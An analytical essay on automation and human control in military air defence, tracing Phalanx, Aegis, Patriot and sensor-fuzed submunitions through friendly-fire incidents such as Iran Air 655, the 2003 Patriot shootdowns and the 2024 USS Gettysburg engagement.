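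The U.S. Department of Defense's list of Gulf War incidents, *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, includes one involving Phalanx. The Pentagon was tracing exposure to depleted uranium, so it recorded the case because of the gun's ammunition, alongside cases in which tanks and aircraft hit American vehicles with the metal. If Jarrett's gun had killed someone on the battleship, there would probably have been a much closer look at the automatic mode.

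In the third incident, on 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practising against a target towed by a US Navy A-6 aircraft. The ship's radar locked on to the A-6 instead of the target, and Phalanx shot the aircraft down. Both crew members ejected safely. According to NavWeaps, a review board found that the gun was in manual control and that Yugiri's gunnery officer had given the order to fire while the A-6 was still within the gun's range.

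The board blamed the officer, who did decide the timing. But the radar had already picked the wrong object, and the officer approved an attack on it. This is level 3 on Sharkey's scale, and it went wrong much as Sharkey feared. One case cannot prove that people trust machines too much, and an officer in a hurry might have made the same mistake with simpler equipment. The NavWeaps page includes its writer's recollection of such a case aboard the destroyer Halsey Powell in 1967. A radar directing the ship's guns locked on to the cable between an aircraft and the target it was towing, and began to follow the cable towards the plane. The crew knew that the radar tended to do this, but they realised what was happening only when a shell burst halfway along the cable.

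### Boats, drones and mortar shells

Other navies developed similar guns. The Soviet Navy's AK-630, a six-barrelled 30 mm gun, entered service in the 1970s, before Phalanx. A radar elsewhere on the ship aims it. The Dutch Goalkeeper, a seven-barrelled 30 mm gun that appeared around 1980, carries its radars on the mount, as Phalanx does, and can run the whole sequence from search to kill assessment by itself. That makes it hard to accept the claim in the U.S. Navy's 2021 fact sheet *MK 15* that Phalanx is the only close-in weapon system in service capable of "autonomously performing" all these steps. The Navy used "autonomously" as a selling point while diplomats argued over whether such guns were autonomous or merely automatic.

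By February 2007, NavWeaps reports, manufacturers had built about 900 Phalanx systems, and 22 navies were using them. But according to Navy records, Phalanx was available for use only 72 to 81 percent of the time from 1997 to 1999. By then attacking missiles were also getting faster, and the Navy was turning to defensive missiles that could hit them farther from the ship. It planned to build its next destroyers without Phalanx.

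After suicide bombers in a boat attacked the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen in October 2000, navies needed a way to stop small craft at close range, which gave them a reason to keep Phalanx. The gun had always had a manual setting for surface targets, but it was primitive. The newest version, Block 1B, had gone to sea just before the attack. It added an infrared camera that let the operator find boats, slow aircraft and helicopters. The Navy now also lists drones among the gun's targets.

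As the list of targets grew, the gun came to rely on an operator for some of them. Against boats, the operator finds the target on the camera and the gun fires in short bursts, with pauses to check the result. Meanwhile the search radar keeps looking for missiles, which the gun can still attack automatically. This division makes sense because a boat takes longer to arrive than a missile and may be carrying fishermen. The crew has to be able to tell fishing boats from attackers, and the three tests for missiles would not help.

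In 2004 the Army's chief of staff, General Peter Schoomaker, asked for better protection against the rockets and mortar shells that were hitting American bases in Iraq. The result was C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), a Phalanx on a trailer with its own generator, linked to radars that detect incoming shells and work out where they came from. The first two systems arrived in Iraq in May 2005. When the radars detect a shell, C-RAM turns on strobe lights to warn people to take cover and authorises the gun to fire. Solid bullets that miss at sea fall into the water, but on land they could hit houses, so C-RAM fires explosive rounds that self-destruct in the air.

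According to NavWeaps, the system could then send a Hunter drone with laser-guided munitions to kill whoever had fired the shell. This was a very different task from hitting the shell, which is always a weapon, because the shell may have come from a street or courtyard with other people in it. Laser-guided munitions normally need someone to mark the target, so a person would ordinarily have been in the loop for the second attack.

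By 2008 more than 30 C-RAM systems were protecting bases in the region, and a spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, said they had defeated 105 attacks. Even if that figure is much too high, the gun had by then been used in combat far more on land than at sea.

Naval Gazing reports only a handful of known missile attacks on ships that carried Phalanx. In 2016, missiles fired from Yemen at the destroyers USS Mason and USS Nitze never came close enough to trigger the gun. Phalanx first shot down a hostile missile in early 2024, 44 years after it joined the fleet, when the destroyer USS Gravely used it against a cruise missile in the Red Sea. The missile had come within a mile of the ship, about six seconds from impact at 300 metres per second. Little else about the engagement is public. Whether the gun was in automatic mode has not been disclosed, but it is hard to imagine the crew using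 any other mode with so little time.

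## The automatic modes of the Aegis combat system

Aegis, which the US Navy has operated since 1983, defends a whole group of ships with missiles that can reach aircraft many miles away, whereas Phalanx defends a single ship at very short range. Aegis connects a powerful radar, computers and the ship's missile launchers. The crew can set it to fire automatically at anything that fits rules they have written, but the Navy normally does not allow this. Aegis ships have nonetheless shot down an Iranian airliner, in 1988, and an American fighter, in 2024. In both cases, a captain made the decision to fire.

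### A defence against massed missiles

During the Cold War, the US Navy expected Soviet bombers, submarines and ships to attack its aircraft carriers together with more missiles than the escorts could handle. American air defence ships of the 1960s generally had to keep a guidance radar pointed at each target until the missile arrived, so a ship with two such radars could fight two attackers at a time. The search radar rotated and updated each contact only once per turn.

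Designers began work on a replacement in the late 1960s. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, describes a radar that can search, follow more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time. The computer steers the radar's beams electronically, so its flat panels do not turn. The missile flies most of the way on autopilot, with corrections from the ship, and needs a guidance radar only near the end, so a few guidance radars can serve many missiles.

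Aegis built on the Naval Tactical Data System, which the Navy began to install in the 1960s. The older system replaced hand-drawn plots with a computer picture that ships shared by radio. Operators entered each contact and marked it with a symbol for friendly, hostile or unknown, and the computer could help them rank threats and choose weapons. Aegis kept the symbols and the idea of a "track", a numbered record of one contact's position, height, course, speed and identity. But its radar could create tracks without an operator, and its computers could carry the sequence through to launch. Each of these changes looked like a modest improvement to a system officers already used.

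From the start, critics in Congress questioned whether Aegis was worth buying. A cruiser cost about $1 billion, and Denny Smith, a Republican congressman from Oregon, accused the Navy of glossing over poor results when the first Aegis cruiser, USS Ticonderoga, fired at target drones in 1983. The Navy ran more tests the next year and reported much better results. The automation itself was no secret. John Gersh described it in "Doctrinal Automation in Naval Combat Systems", published in the *Naval Engineers Journal* in May 1987, the month of the attack on USS Stark.

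### Rules that crews write

The crew controls the automation through doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that operators type in at a console. A statement can refer to a contact's type (air, surface or underwater), position, height, course, speed, identity in the system, and response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. Before a deployment, the crew gathers data on the missiles and aircraft it is likely to meet and writes statements accordingly. It should update the statements when the ship moves to another region. An Aegis crew writes much of the target profile itself, whereas Phalanx's designers built in three tests and left the crew only the speed limits to adjust.

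Suppose a crew expects sea-skimming missiles from the north-east. It might write an invented rule like this one, under which Aegis engages a contact if all of the following are true:

- It is in the air, to the north-east, and within 20 nautical miles.
- It is flying below 1,000 feet and faster than 550 knots.
- Its course will take it within two miles of the ship.
- It has no "friendly" label and gives no friendly military reply to an IFF challenge.

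A missile now appears 12 miles to the north-east, 50 feet above the water, flying straight at the ship at 650 knots. It sends no reply, meets every condition, and is about 66 seconds from impact.

An airliner in the same direction, also 12 miles away, is heading straight for the ship. It is climbing through 12,000 feet at 380 knots, and its transponder sends a civilian code. It meets the conditions on position and course, as well as the last condition, since a civilian code is not a friendly military reply. The computer takes no action against it because the airliner does not meet the conditions on height and speed.

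Small changes to the rule would alter that result. If the crew feared a fighter carrying bombs, it might drop the height limit and lower the minimum speed to 350 knots, and the airliner would then meet every condition. A careful crew would add an exception for civilian aircraft, but this would protect the airliner only if a person or the IFF equipment had identified it correctly.

The mode determines what happens once a contact meets a rule. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes four modes. In manual mode, a person starts every engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer calculates how to hit the contacts the doctrine selects, and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM, named after the ship's Standard missiles, automates more of the preparation, but a person must still act before the ship fires. In Auto-Special, the ship fires at whatever meets the rule unless someone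 stops it. Only this mode puts the crew on the loop and makes Aegis an autonomous weapon.

US Navy practice keeps the crew in the loop. According to Montgomery, a Navy commander, crews write a pause for human approval into the doctrine statements. The Fire Inhibit Switch, which takes a key, is a physical safeguard. When it is off, the missile launchers cannot fire, whatever the computer has calculated.

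Montgomery interviewed operators from Aegis ships, who gave two reasons for the pause. They thought a person should always decide whether to use lethal force, and that this person should be the commanding officer. They also did not trust Aegis enough to let it fire unprompted, partly because they did not fully understand how the doctrine statements would interact, and partly because they knew that radars sometimes miss real objects or detect ones that aren't there.

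Even a well-written rule can produce the wrong result, because the computer applies it to radar data that may be inaccurate. Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* reports a comparison of 20 live-fire exercises in which the distance at which the Aegis radar began to track a target varied by a factor of three to four with temperature, humidity, sea state and other conditions. The atmosphere can also bend radar beams so that a target seems to change direction. By 2001 Navy crews had successfully tested instruments that measure these conditions, but hardly any ships received them. After missiles were fired at American ships in the Red Sea in 2016, the Navy changed its Aegis doctrine to allow for effects it had never observed in a live engagement.

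Montgomery nevertheless concludes that the Navy relies too heavily on human approval. The paper opens with an invented attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The key is off, as is normal in peacetime, and supersonic missiles hit the ship seconds after the alarm. The time pressure is realistic, since a missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers 30 kilometres in about half a minute. Montgomery also argues that people under such pressure are worse at telling attackers from bystanders than American policy assumes, and that better automation might protect civilians as well as crews. The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 supports the first claim.

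### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later, Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report and the comments of the senior officers who reviewed it.

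The crew had reasons to expect an attack. After the Stark disaster the previous year, the Navy had told captains that they need not wait for someone to shoot at them. Intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July holiday, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. The regional command had also instructed ships to identify every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", a blanket rule much like a doctrine statement, but applied by people.

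The Vincennes recorded its radar data and every button its operators pressed, so investigators could compare what the crew believed with the computer's data. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

| Local time | Distance | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:47 | 47 | An aircraft at 900 feet after take-off | Labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile" |
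| 10:50 | 40 | A civilian transponder code | Reported an F-14 and kept sending radio warnings |
| 10:51 | 28 | The aircraft still approaching | The captain told headquarters he would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 10:52 | 20 | A climb through 10,000 feet | The captain held fire |
| Just before 10:54 | 15 to 12 | A continuing climb | An operator reported that it was descending |
| 10:54:05 | About 10 | A height of about 13,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |

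Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds after the captain, Will Rogers, turned the key, and they hit the airliner 21 seconds later. The airliner had stayed inside its assigned air corridor, and its crew never answered the warnings.

The key shows that Aegis needed a human decision to fire, so the ship was not in Auto-Special. Rogers had even let his own 20-mile deadline pass because the ship had not detected the radar signals he expected from an attacking fighter. Under the classification in US policy, in this mode Aegis was a semi-autonomous weapon with a human in the loop.

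The F-14 report came from an operator who had challenged the aircraft on a separate IFF unit. The operator had set the unit to listen for replies from the distance of the Bandar Abbas area, and would have had to move this setting by hand to follow the aircraft as it flew away. A military code came back once, probably from an aircraft on the ground, which was most likely an F-14 according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. The ship's main radar system never registered the military code, but the first report had convinced most of the team. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial airliner.

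The error about height is harder to explain. The commanders followed the battle on four large screens, each 42 inches square, which could show a track's identity, course and speed but not its height in real time. Real-time height appeared only as figures on a small text display at a console. The operator who kept calling out that the aircraft was descending had such a display, and it would have shown the height steadily increasing.

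Fogarty brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to find out how this could happen. The report's explanation was "scenario fulfilment", in which a person already certain of being under attack may reject information that does not fit, or misread it as information that does. The operator was sure the aircraft was an F-14, and by the end was shouting, partly out of concern that officers busy with the gunboats would forget about it. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on the reports without looking at the display in front of him. He later said he had no reason to doubt the people making them.

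Rogers was watching the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship had made a sharp turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. He did not usually read the text display because his operators were better trained to do it. He therefore based his decision on a height he had been told, although the computer had the correct one the whole time.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the last report of a rapid descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an attacker could still have struck from the aircraft's real height. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Before the investigation, he had also publicly repeated some of the crew's mistakes. The Los Angeles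 Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists his early statements that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor, all of which Fogarty found to be wrong.

Crowe recommended redesigning the displays so that a captain could find vital information, including whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, without looking from one screen to another. Crist asked for research on how stress affects crews in complex warships and said he would correct the instruction about tracks from Iran. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and said that nobody would face discipline. Crist had censured one officer, but papers that the U.S. Department of Defense released with the report show that Carlucci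 had the censure withdrawn.

### The hearings and the argument over blame

The Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing on the investigation in September 1988. In October psychologists told a House panel how stress and expectation can distort perception. In 1990 the Navy started a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), in which teams handled simulated encounters with ambiguous aircraft while researchers tested new training methods and displays. One experimental display listed the evidence that a contact was hostile next to the evidence that it was not. This was a sensible response to scenario fulfilment because it showed people evidence against their expectations that they might not look for themselves.

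The reports, hearings and later studies give conflicting accounts of Flight 655's last minutes. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a paper on the shootdown, uses these discrepancies to argue that investigators need better methods for establishing how such decisions come about. Most of the public argument, though, has been over whether to blame the crew or the system.

The Pentagon blamed mistakes by the crew but did not consider those mistakes culpable. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data and given their captain false information. Crowe wrote that Aegis "performed as designed" and that its makers had never advertised it as able to distinguish aircraft types. The recordings support his first claim for the sensors, which tracked the airliner accurately from take-off.

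Bode and Watts argue that the operators of such systems are "unintentionally, set up to fail". They mostly supervise, but they must still make the hardest judgement, and in very little time. The official report contains much of the evidence for this view. Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make his final decision. The large screens did not show the one figure that might have made him hesitate, and the IFF unit made it easy to attribute one aircraft's reply to another.

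The second view explains more because it accounts for why several trained people made compatible mistakes at once. Crowe conceded part of it when he recommended redesigning the displays. But it can also excuse too much, since an experienced officer did not glance at the console in front of him and nothing in Aegis stopped him from doing so.

The argument over displays also leaves out Rogers's earlier decisions. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, officers of the frigate USS Sides recall that some weeks before 3 July, Rogers ordered their ship to fall in behind an Iranian warship. The frigate's captain protested that this would inflame the situation. On 3 July Vincennes was again close to Iranian forces, and near a busy airport, which removed much of the warning time that a long-range radar is meant to provide.

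In Auto-Special, a rule written for low, fast missiles, like the invented one above, would have spared the airliner, because the computer would have used the recorded altitude and not the one an operator was shouting. A rule written to stop an Iranian fighter might still have led the ship to fire. If it covered any approaching aircraft labelled hostile, Flight 655 would have met its conditions within a minute or so of take-off, because the crew had already given it that label. Automation would have removed the error about altitude, but it could have acted on the mistaken label much sooner, without Rogers's pause at 20 miles.

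### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit a fighter moments after its two crew members ejected, and they survived with minor injuries. The other missile passed within one or two plane-lengths of the second fighter. The ship also tracked a third fighter as a target but did not fire at it. According to the American Homefront Project (2025), a public radio reporting project, Gettysburg carried the latest version of Aegis.

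The Navy released a redacted report in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the carrier group attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening and that the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected. Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had not helped plan the attack. Its crew mistook the Navy F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles.

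Several pieces of equipment that might have prevented the mistake were not working properly. The ship's IFF system had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on duty did not know it was down. Link 16, the data network through which aircraft report their positions, had broken down repeatedly. The radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty. Gettysburg had also reduced its own radar coverage until shortly before the engagement so that a helicopter could land.

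Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that people on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Two fighters therefore entered the system as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The investigators attributed this partly to an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Identification had also failed in 1988, when a stray reply gave an airliner a military identity, but this time the reply was missing.

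The crew of the first fighter watched the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The carrier group's watch officer could have ordered the ship to cease fire but did not do so for almost five minutes. A person on the loop needs to understand what is happening and have a working communications channel, as well as the authority to intervene. The staff supervising Gettysburg did not understand what was happening until too late.

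The investigators held the captain, Justin Hodges, responsible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes their finding that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" on the information available. The investigators also faulted sailors up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the attack. Hodges left the ship in January 2025.

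In this case the Navy judged the captain more harshly than in 1988, which seems fair. Rogers faced one unidentified aircraft from a hostile country during a gunfight, while Hodges was defending a carrier whose own aircraft were returning to land, so friendly contacts near the ship were to be expected. But Hodges had poor information for reasons that went well beyond his ship. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from faulty equipment and limited training.

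The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the mistake to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a superior is about to make an error. It leaves out the equipment, so a reader would think that the equipment had worked properly and that only people were at fault.

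Montgomery had found operators who distrusted Aegis, while the investigators found a crew that trusted it too much. Both findings can be true, because sailors who would hesitate to let the computer launch a missile may still believe the label "unknown" on a screen, especially if the system has usually been right. Requiring a person to approve each shot guards against the computer firing at the wrong moment, but it does much less to protect against a wrong label, because the person approving the shot sees the same label.

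A Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. By then, more than 30 American surface warships had fought around the Red Sea. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives.

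## Patriot and the friendly-fire deaths of 2003

The US Army fielded Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, in January 1984, soon after the Navy began to operate Aegis. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. A British board of inquiry, a Pentagon advisory panel and the Army's own psychologists then examined the role of automation in the shootdowns.

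### Two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. The computer compares each object's speed, height, range and angle of descent with stored criteria, and checks whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. It then shows the crew a symbol for the kind of threat, such as a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal.

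In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes are levels 3 and 4 on Sharkey's scale. In both, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and tells its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the logic of the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight the opening minutes of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a high risk of error was tolerable. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace. Hawley's early studies supported the view that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software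 handled ambiguous cases badly, and the Army at first told crews not to use it.

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode and fired at Iraqi Scuds. Analysts have disputed how many they hit, but the Army was pleased with the system. Hawley thinks this made the Army complacent, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper applying research on automation to air defence, and urged the people who developed Patriot and its training to be careful with the automatic mode. They did not act on his advice, and the Army went on to cut crews' training and put less experienced people at the controls.

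### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile heading straight for them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no answer and fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

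The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a landing aircraft could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF had also failed. The ground crew had tested its encrypted mode before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by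 radio through a neighbouring battery, and its crew knew little about what else was in the air.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the whole sequence from classification to impact took three minutes. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the board, if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

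The British summary describes a crew deciding whether to engage, which suggests semi-automatic mode, though it does not name the mode. Hawley attributes both 2003 losses to relying on the automatic mode.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. The Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence and officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, gave Parliament a longer list of causes, including the wide criteria and rules of engagement too weak to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The British list is more useful because transponders will sometimes fail.

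### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any further shot. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, was flying a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that his last e-mail home described American Patriot missiles as one of the main dangers.

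According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference made Patriot report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that steers itself into its target with its own seeker. The seeker found White's aircraft instead of a ballistic missile, and White was killed.

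The safeguard had added a human step, but the person taking it did not realise that this step was now the decision to fire. After the order, nobody had to approve the launch, though the crew could still abort the missile in flight.

NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports, without further detail, the finding in CENTCOM's published summary that two Patriot batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures. Hawley, who led the research laboratory's study of the incidents, explains more, but the incidents also vindicated him, which is a reason for some caution. In both accounts, the soldiers thought the jet was a missile.

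An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer at headquarters because he had not aborted the missile. Hawley called this hindsight because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that CENTCOM took more than 20 months to release its findings. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

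### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force on Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is classified, but the published summary calls Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The task force counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

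Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, within reach of some 60 Patriot batteries. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but two of the 11 targets it engaged, or 18 percent, were friendly. Crews therefore had good reason to doubt a hostile symbol, even if the computer rarely made mistakes. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles that month, two mistakes would have been about 0.2 percent of engagements. The task force accepted that Patriot would need to operate largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, but thought this a poor match for the war in Iraq. Patriot was not assigned to shoot down aircraft there.

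The task force also found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and its members were "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share information as well as commanders often assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The task force recommended repairing the IFF, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It admitted that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the shootdowns.

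### Hawley on monitoring

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander at Fort Bliss, where the Army trained its air defenders, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The question went to Hawley, who says the shootdowns did not surprise him.

His argument starts with how automation changes the operator's job. In older systems, operators carried out the engagement themselves and so kept track of the situation. With Patriot in automatic mode, they watch a computer do it and are supposed to step in if it goes wrong. People do this badly because they cannot stay vigilant for hours while nothing happens. Each day without a mistake also gives them more confidence in the machine, until they skip checks they should make. When something goes wrong, they are slow to notice and have to work out the situation from scratch. Meanwhile,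 the skills they need fade from lack of use.

Hawley concludes that more automation often calls for more training, but the Army had provided less. Crews learned drills by rote and qualified by performing them correctly, which did not prepare them for situations the drills left out. Simulators are of limited help, because it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they are most needed. An automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in his words, "a de facto fully automated system". He is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision.

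Boredom explains the two shootdowns less well than the rest of Hawley's argument does. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed its symbol, sent a challenge and acted within about a minute, and the officer at battalion headquarters was busy giving orders. They trusted the computer's classification too much and, in the second case, had a poor grasp of what the system would do next. Training could improve both. A crew that had practised with false alarms might have waited for the Tornado to change course, so Hawley's evidence suggests that training could help more than his gloomiest remarks imply.

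He would keep automatic modes because, he writes, a mass of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who controlled the system too tightly. Montgomery also cites the shortage of time in arguing for more trust in automated defences, but only if people can predict what the machine will do and trace how it reached a decision, which Patriot's crews could not do in 2003.

Hawley is scathing about the official answer to such worries, a requirement for "positive human control". American air and missile defences had operated under it for roughly 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined it. In his experience it had little effect on how the Army developed or used these systems, and officials considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

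### What changed afterwards

The quickest and most drastic change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which had authority over Patriot units, barred them from firing even in self-defence without its specific permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a crew can get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. It did no harm, because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

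The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It added more checks on decisions to fire, taught cases like those of 2003 in its courses, and trained operators to question the computer's classification. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became really proficient. In tests of new software, crews continued to make similar mistakes when events departed from the script. Patriot still had an automatic mode. The RAF's commander recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

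Journalists covered the case mostly as a story about a faulty and expensive weapon. In *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Texas television station, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded $3 billion system had contributed to White's death. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, covered the debate over Patriot's performance, and the blog Arms Control Wonk discussed the task force's complaint about the neglected IFF. The trade newspaper SpaceNews came closest to the later debate on autonomous weapons. Eight years before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began, it reported that the task force had found that Patriot was given "too much autonomy".

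Hawley's essay appeared in a CNAS series on the ethics of autonomy, with a preface by Scharre, so the issue did eventually reach people outside his profession. Bode and Watts, whose 2021 study includes the Patriot shootdowns, conclude that experts' criticism of air defence systems led to some tactical changes but no fundamental reconsideration of whether to keep automating them. Hawley's account supports this conclusion for Patriot.

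### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

On 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake and that all six crew members ejected safely. It does not explain the mistake or identify the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still lists the aircraft only as destroyed by friendly fire.

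According to the aviation website Air Data News, unnamed officials have told reporters that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired the missiles, but neither government has publicly confirmed this. Investigators have published no finding on whether automation played a part. If the F/A-18 did fire them, a pilot shot the aircraft down, and the incident has little to do with systems like Patriot.

On 4 December another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot ejected. CENTCOM's preliminary investigation attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Two days later, with the full investigation still under way, the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that the department would use that phrase in place of "friendly fire" (Toropin, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the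 Middle East*, 2026).

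## Sensor-fuzed submunitions and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty

Unlike a Patriot crew, which can abort a missile fired by mistake, soldiers who fire a sensor-fuzed shell cannot stop it in flight. The shell carries small warheads, called submunitions, to an area where the soldiers expect to find tanks. Each submunition searches the area with its own sensors and fires if something matches its target profile. The soldiers choose the place and time of the attack but not the specific vehicle that is hit. US policy nevertheless classes such weapons as semi-autonomous.

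In 2008 more than a hundred governments agreed to ban cluster munitions, which scatter submunitions over a wide area, because of the harm they do to civilians. The treaty exempts some sensor-fuzed weapons, and one condition for the exemption is that each submunition can find a target by itself.

### How a submunition finds a vehicle

American, Soviet and European engineers developed these weapons from the 1970s onwards, mainly to destroy armoured vehicles. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) describes how several of them work, including BONUS, a French-Swedish artillery shell with two submunitions.

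The shell ejects two cylinders between 800 and 2,200 metres above the target area. The cylinders slow down and release the submunitions. Each submunition unfolds two asymmetrical wings and falls at 45 metres per second while spinning 15 times a second, dropping three metres with every turn. Its sensors point down at a slant and sweep a circle on the ground that shrinks as the submunition falls. In less than four seconds, the sensors cover 32,000 square metres, the area of a circle about 200 metres across.

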